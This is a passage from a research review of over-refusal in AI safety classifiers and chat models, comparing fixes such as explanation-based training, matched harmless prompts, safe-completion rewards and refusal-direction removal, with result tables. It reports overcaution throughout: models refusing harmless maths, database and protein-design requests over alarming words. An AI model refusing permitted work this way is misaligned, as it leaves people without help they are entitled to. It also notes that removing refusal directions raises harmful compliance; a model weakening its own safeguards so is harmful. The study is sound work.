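Training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent could address sensitivity to single words more directly. *The Illusion of Intent* tests this for probes that read a model's activations. Ordinary probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones perfectly, but when telltale words were removed, they got more than 90 percent of comparisons backwards. Training on pairs made the probes substantially more robust on prompts with shared vocabulary, though only in a preliminary pilot.

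### Classifiers that reason or read a policy

Other developers have changed the classification method. *Safety Reconstructed* tests LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a model trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of injection attacks. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8 percent on prompts with one such word to 10.6 percent on those with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5 percent.

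ShieldGemma also flagged none, but it had the lowest average recall of the six guards that Tasawong and colleagues tested. A zero false alarm rate is therefore impressive only if the guard also catches harmful prompts. LLaDA-Guard reportedly does well on other benchmarks, so excessive leniency is less likely to explain its result.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained guards on verdicts and explanations together, which might help them notice, for example, that "kill" refers to a computer process. In most cases, these guards had fewer false positives on XSTest than a guard trained on verdicts alone. The best version reached an F1 score of 92.9 there, below the 94.8 that Tasawong and colleagues measured for WildGuard, a guard without this training.

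Having guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict has not reliably helped. The two GuardReasoner models do this, yet refusal phrases misled them more than they misled most other guards, and these models retained the most errors after masking. The two Nemotron guards allow a closer comparison, since only one of them reasons first. Refusal phrases had a larger effect than the control sentences by 1.4 points in the reasoning guard and 0.3 points in the other. Both effects are small, and the models differ in size, but there is no sign of a benefit from reasoning.

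Karne tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, which reasons about a written policy before it answers. It flagged 59 percent of the indirect requests and 76 percent of the blunt ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 79 points for Llama Guard 3 and 45 for WildGuard. But gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's gap is smaller partly because it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, nearly all of which WildGuard caught.

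Between 17 and 25 percent of requests also got different verdicts in identical runs, so Karne used a majority vote over three runs. Most of the model's scores were so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1 percent false alarm rate lay within a hundred-millionth of 1, where rounding differences can decide the verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was much more consistent in Zhou and colleagues' test of added sentences.

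A written policy lets an operator change the rules without retraining, but its wording can also affect the verdict. Weng and colleagues saw this again on a third benchmark, where equivalent rewrites of the policy flipped more verdicts than noise did for three of their four smaller judges. In the main test, rewrites flipped no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than noise did, so stronger models may avoid the problem.

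Better instructions can help considerably, as they did for GPT-4o-mini in the same test. That result is stronger evidence than comparisons between different guards because only the instructions changed, but the test involved whole added sentences, not single words. None of these trials directly tested whether a fix reduces sensitivity to single words. Such a test would run one classifier with and without reasoning, or with two versions of its policy, on harmless prompts before and after a checked synonym swap.

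## Trials of fixes for over-refusing chat models

Developers have more ways to reduce over-refusal in a chat model than in a safety classifier, because a chat model writes a whole reply rather than just a label. They can change the answers or the prompts in the training data, change what training rewards, or adjust the model while it is running. As with classifiers, a fix has to work on words and datasets that its developers did not use, without making the model answer more harmful requests.

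### Explaining the problem without a stock refusal

The keyword experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that a simple way to reduce over-refusal is to leave stock refusals out of the training answers. Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, who ran the experiment, compared several kinds of answer to the same 256 harmful queries. Some answers contained a stock refusal, some an explanation of what was wrong with the request, and some both. In another version, the explanation was specific to the request, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". The table shows the share of test prompts each model complied with.

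| Model | Training answers | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal only | 56% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
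| Mistral 7B | Refusal and explanation | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation that names the request | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |

Leaving out the stock refusal raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39 to 71 percent. Compliance reached 80 percent with explanations that named the request, but only 66 percent with explanations that deliberately avoided naming it. A model cannot predict an explanation about counterfeiting from a general sign of danger, so explanations that name the request probably force it to use more of the prompt.

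Compliance with harmful requests also rose, by up to 8 points for Mistral, but the increase depends on which model judged the replies. The table uses Llama 3.3 70B's judgments. When GPT-5.1 was the judge, the models trained on explanations complied with at most 5 percent of either harmful set. On four benchmarks that include disguised harmful requests, training on explanations alone was about as safe as training on refusals with explanations. Llama complied with 20 percent of these requests after the first kind of training and 21 percent after the second, and Mistral with 15 and 16 percent. Training on bare refusals was less safe, with compliance of 25 percent for Llama and 27 percent for Mistral.

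Kim and Kim tested other possible reasons for the improvement. Explanations are longer than stock refusals, but cutting them to one sentence, about the length of a refusal, preserved most of the gain. The ranking stayed the same with up to eight times as much safety data. Models trained on stock refusals did not catch up when given a cue to think step by step at run time.

Leaving stock refusals out of examples can reduce over-refusal even without training. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt with worked examples, including two that showed how to handle a harmful request. Llama complied with 81 percent of XSTest's harmless questions when those two examples contained only explanations, compared with 52 percent when a stock refusal came before the explanations. Mistral's rate rose from 49 to 72 percent when the stock refusal was left out.

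General ability is harder to assess. The average score on six tests changed by less than one point in both models, but Llama's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 52.3 to 46.5 while Mistral's rose from 46.6 to 50.9. Changes this large in opposite directions look more like variation between training runs than harm from the method. A bigger limitation is that Kim and Kim started from base models, so their results do not show whether explanations would fix a finished chat model that already refuses too much.

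### Harmless prompts built from harmful ones

Explanations change how a model declines harmful requests, but they don't add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones to the training data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues built such requests from the harmful training data. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful query, then rewrote the query to keep those events but remove the harmful purpose. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, the process started again. The researchers added 248 of these prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the training data.

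A "refusal trigger" here is the harmless text that remains after rewriting a harmful request, such as "create a video" or "can you help me". It is almost the opposite of a trigger word like "kill", which the rewriting tends to remove.

The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B model refused harmless prompts with and without supervised safety training. One version of the training added about 22,000 general instructions, and the other added the 248 matched prompts.

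| Harmless test prompts | Before safety training | General instructions added | Matched prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary dialogue) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database tasks) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched prompts almost eliminated refusals of maths and database tasks, but the model still refused more than half of the prompts that sound harmful. This would be expected if the model learned from the new data that ordinary events are harmless but got little practice with harm words. Xue and colleagues write that their data reduces refusal to below the original level, but in this test refusal stayed above that level on all five sets.

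They attribute the large gains on maths and database tasks to ambiguous technical words such as "drop" and "inject". This explanation does not fit the maths problems, which rarely contain such words. The version with general instructions refuses 96 percent of school maths problems even after training on 22,000 helpful answers, so it has probably learned to refuse almost everything and may be an unusually weak comparison.

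The comparison was fairer with reinforcement learning, because neither version of the model refused any maths problems. The matched prompts still reduced refusals on Hard-1K from 98 to 57 percent. But the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests the model answered rose from 8 to 25 percent, whereas with supervised training it rose only from 1 to 8 percent.

The gain also depends on a close match between the harmless and harmful prompts. With looser rewrites, which could each drop one event or detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21 to 55 percent. A developer would therefore need new matched prompts whenever the harmful training data changed.

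### FalseReject and structured answers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated a much larger set of harmless prompts in *FalseReject*. A language model first extracted people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts and recorded how they were related. A second model used these to write a prompt that sounded harmful but was not, and a third judged whether the prompt was unsafe and gave feedback. They kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. The training set has 15,000 prompts on 44 topics, and the test set has another 1,100, which human annotators checked.

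Each training answer distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a short summary. For reasoning models, a written chain of thought comes first.

The researchers trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that received a useful answer, including partial answers.

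| Model | FalseReject test set | OR-Bench Hard-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57 → 99% | 45 → 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 → 99% | 53 → 77% |

Both models improved on OR-Bench, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not use for training, but much less than on FalseReject's own test set. Some of what the models learned is therefore probably specific to how the pipeline writes prompts. OR-Bench also covers familiar safety topics, so it does not test whether the models improved on topics outside FalseReject's 44.

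The scoring makes it hard to tell whether these models distinguish harmless from harmful requests, because a cautious partial answer counts as a success on both. A model that responded to every prompt with general information and a warning could score 100 percent on both, and FalseReject's training answers come close to that pattern. Adding the examples with written reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's success rate to between 98 and 100 percent on all four harmful sets and both harmless ones. That is a good result for safety, but it does not show how often the model fully answered harmless requests.

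These two models' scores on general knowledge and maths stayed about the same or rose. The trained models also resisted several known attacks at least as well as before.

### Keeping the sensitive words and reversing the intent

Neither method ensures that the harmless prompts contain the words to which a particular model reacts. Liu, Sun and colleagues designed DeShortcut-Align, a training method for reasoning models, to do this. It first masks each token of a harmful prompt in turn and measures how much the log-probability of the model's refusal changes:

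score(token) = | average log p(refusal, token masked) − average log p(refusal, full prompt) |

Each average covers the tokens of the refusal. If masking a token in the request lowers the average from −0.2 to −1.1, that token's score is 0.9. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and another model writes a helpful answer to it.

The last part of the method deals with formatting cues from the chat template around each message. Training hides the template from the model's attention and rewards the model for still giving the same safe answer.

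The table compares DeShortcut-Align with ordinary reinforcement learning for safety. The refusal rates are averages over XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, and the reasoning score is the average across four tests of maths, programming and general knowledge.

| Model | Harmless refused, no safety training | Harmless refused, ordinary → new method | Harmful blocked, ordinary → new method | Reasoning score, ordinary → new method |
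|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.7% | 74.3 → 31.0% | 99.9 → 97.1% | 63.9 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 3.0% | 42.3 → 20.3% | 99.5 → 95.0% | 73.9 → 76.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.3% | 34.0 → 18.7% | 99.6 → 98.3% | 77.7 → 78.5 |

Over-refusal fell by about half but remained well above the rate before safety training. Protection also weakened, with the 14-billion-parameter model letting through 5 percent of harmful requests instead of 0.5 percent. However, the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 98 percent of three other types of attack, compared with 93 percent after ordinary training.

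Nearly all the reduction in over-refusal came from the harmless rewrites. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 70 percent of the harmless prompts. Without template hiding, it refused 29 percent, slightly fewer than with the full method. Hiding the template mainly helped the model keep blocking harmful requests when the usual formatting was missing.

In a version with supervised training, a model trained on ordinary safety data refused 48.7 percent of harmless prompts. Rewrites based on the highest-scoring words reduced this to 28.0 percent, while rewrites based on random words reduced it to 35.3 percent, about two thirds of the improvement. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones therefore seem to help even when they do not contain the model's strongest triggers, although Liu, Sun and colleagues did not report results separately for words that were missing from the rewrites.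 The random words reduced safety more, with the share of harmful requests blocked falling from 90 to 80 percent, compared with 86 percent for the highest-scoring words.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

All of these methods still train a model to decide whether to answer or decline each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different objective, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The paper's example of the problem is a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which was only slightly more explicit about its aim, though any danger from the details would be the same in both cases.

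Safe-completion training scores the answer on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a borderline request scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, and gets a reward of 0.2. A general overview with scores of 0.6 and 1.0 gets 0.6, and a bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1.0 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the overview. For a harmless request, a full answer gets 1.0, so refusing because of an alarming word greatly reduces the reward. Training can correct that mistake only if it includes harmless requests that contain alarming words.

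The wording of a request still affects the response under this method, partly by design. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should decline when the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if it could otherwise provide the information. In the first stage of training, the model also learns to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal that offers alternatives.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how the scale is defined, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and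 a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with these results. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them benign, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model's helpfulness score was about half a point higher.

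The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 shows larger gains, including safety improvements of 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those models also differ in many other ways. Neither comparison used minimal pairs, so the results do not show whether sensitivity to single words fell, though that is plausible. Over-refusal persists in OpenAI's later models. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 58 percent of the benign protein-design prompts, although the chat model's training may not be the only cause of such refusals.

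*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related method that works at run time. It steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, which could make a mistaken refusal more useful, but it is designed not to change which requests the model refuses.

### Removing a false-refusal direction

Retraining is expensive, so other researchers adjust the activations of a finished model. Removing a general refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to isolate the part that causes false refusals. They computed one direction, r, from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and another, w, from the difference between pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts. They then subtracted the overlap:

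w′ = w − λ(r · w)r

Here r has length 1. With λ = 1, the new direction w′ is at right angles to r, so removing w′ should leave correct refusals mostly intact. A smaller λ leaves some overlap between w′ and r, which makes the model more permissive with ambiguous requests.

In Llama 2 7B, removing the uncorrected direction raised compliance with Hard-1K prompts from 15 to 100 percent, but it also raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2 to 46 percent. Removing the corrected direction raised compliance to 66 percent on Hard-1K prompts and 3 percent on harmful prompts.

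Across five models, however, the gain shrank as the test prompts became less like those used to find the direction. Compliance rose by an average of 26 percentage points on other prompts from Hard-1K, 12 points on 66 difficult XSTest questions and 2 points on OKTest. One model already complied with 96 percent of OKTest prompts, but the others started between 59 and 67 percent, so they had room to improve. Average compliance with the harmful requests in JailbreakBench rose from 3.8 to 5.0 percent, and MMLU scores fell by less than one point in every model.

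Wang and colleagues compared their corrected direction with SCANS, which classifies each request before deciding how to steer the model. Llama 2 7B complied with 92 percent of XSTest's harmless questions with SCANS and 85 percent with the corrected direction. But with SCANS it also complied with 6.5 percent of the harmful questions, up from none with the corrected direction, and scored almost 7 points lower on MMLU.

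Kim and Kim tried to apply the corrected direction to their own models trained on explanations, but every candidate direction disturbed the models' general behavior too much. They were able to combine their training with SCANS and with SelfCD, which suppresses refusal-related tokens as the model writes.

| Training answers, Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest, no run-time fix | With SelfCD | With SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|
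| Refusal and explanation | 39% | 50% | 52% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 80% | 74% |

Changing the training answers reduced over-refusal more than either run-time fix did, and the two kinds of fix worked together. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 7 percent or below in all of these combinations.

Zhang and colleagues tested their harm-word direction more directly on new vocabulary. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting half a dose of it lowered refusal by 8 points on prompts and words that they had not used to compute it. The same dose narrowly failed a safety check on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The researchers had allowed for an increase of 2 points, but the data were compatible with an increase of up to 2.4. The model followed instructions about as well as before, even at doses six times as large.

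More recent work tries to make steering more selective. Adding a refusal direction to make a model safer can also cause over-refusal. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts the direction so that harmless prompts produce nearly the same activations as in the unsteered model, while harmful prompts produce nearly the same ones as under full steering. *EmoRSS* (2026) uses 32 directions instead of one to address refusals caused by emotional wording.

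### Editing the request at run time

Other run-time fixes act on individual words. Yuan and colleagues, who created XSB, used the attribution method SHAP to find the words that seemed to cause a refusal. They then tried three fixes: telling the model to ignore those words, having a language model rephrase the request, and reducing the model's attention to the words while making refusal-related output less likely. The table averages their results for four Llama models.

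| Fix | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.2% | 40.0 points |
| Ignore-word instruction | 93.0% | 52.6% | 40.4 points |
| Rephrasing | 97.7% | 53.3% | 44.4 points |
| Attention steering | 95.7% | 61.0% | 34.7 points |

The last column is Youden's J in percentage points, as in the analysis of RefusalBench. Attention steering made the models more willing to answer but worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The ignore-word instruction hardly changed this ability. Only rephrasing clearly improved it, but rephrasing also raised compliance with harmful prompts in all four models.

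A likely reason is that these fixes don't distinguish words that mislead the model from words it needs to recognize harm. Telling the model to ignore "house" in the question about blowing up a house would remove the main evidence of harm. Rephrasing keeps the request but may replace blunt words with milder ones. Zhang and colleagues' synonym swaps also reduced refusals of harmful prompts.

The models answered half of the harmful prompts even without a fix, which is surprisingly high. Some of those prompts may be mild, or the scoring may have been lenient. It is therefore uncertain how much the fixes reduced safety, although every fix reduced it in every model.

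### How far the tests reached

For training methods, the table shows changes relative to similar training without the fix. "Not tested" under "new words" means the study did not report separate results for words absent from the data used to build the fix.

| Fix | New words | New domains or datasets | Harmful requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on explanations only | Not tested | Compliance up 18 to 32 points on XSTest and OKTest; domains not tested separately | Compliance changed by −1 to +6 points | Average changed by less than 1 point in two models |
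| Matched harmless prompts | Not tested | Few refusals in maths and database tasks; more than half of Hard-1K still refused | Compliance up 2 to 7 points after supervised training of Llama 3, and up to 17 after reinforcement learning | Not tested; the study counted refusals of maths problems, not correct answers |
| FalseReject | Not tested | Useful answers up 20 to 24 points on Hard-1K in two models; topics outside its 44 not tested | No loss, but partial answers count as safe | Little change or a small gain in the same two models |
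| DeShortcut-Align, reinforcement learning | Not tested | Refusals down 15 to 43 points on three outside benchmarks; domains not tested separately | Share blocked down 1 to 5 points | Up 1 to 3 points |
| Safe completions | Not tested | More helpful on production prompts; unseen domains not tested | Similar or better safety overall | Not tested |
| Removing a corrected false-refusal direction | Not tested | Compliance up 12 points on XSTest and 2 on OKTest | Compliance up about 1 point | MMLU down by less than 1 point |
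| Steering along the harm-word direction | Refusal down 8 points in one model | Refusals down on Hard-1K; domains not tested separately | An increase of more than 2 points not ruled out | Instruction following unchanged in one model |
| Ignore-word instruction | Not tested | Not tested outside XSB | Compliance up 2 points | Not tested |
| Rephrasing | Not tested | Not tested outside XSB | Compliance up 3 points | Not tested |
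| Attention steering | Not tested | Not tested outside XSB | Compliance up 11 points | Not tested |
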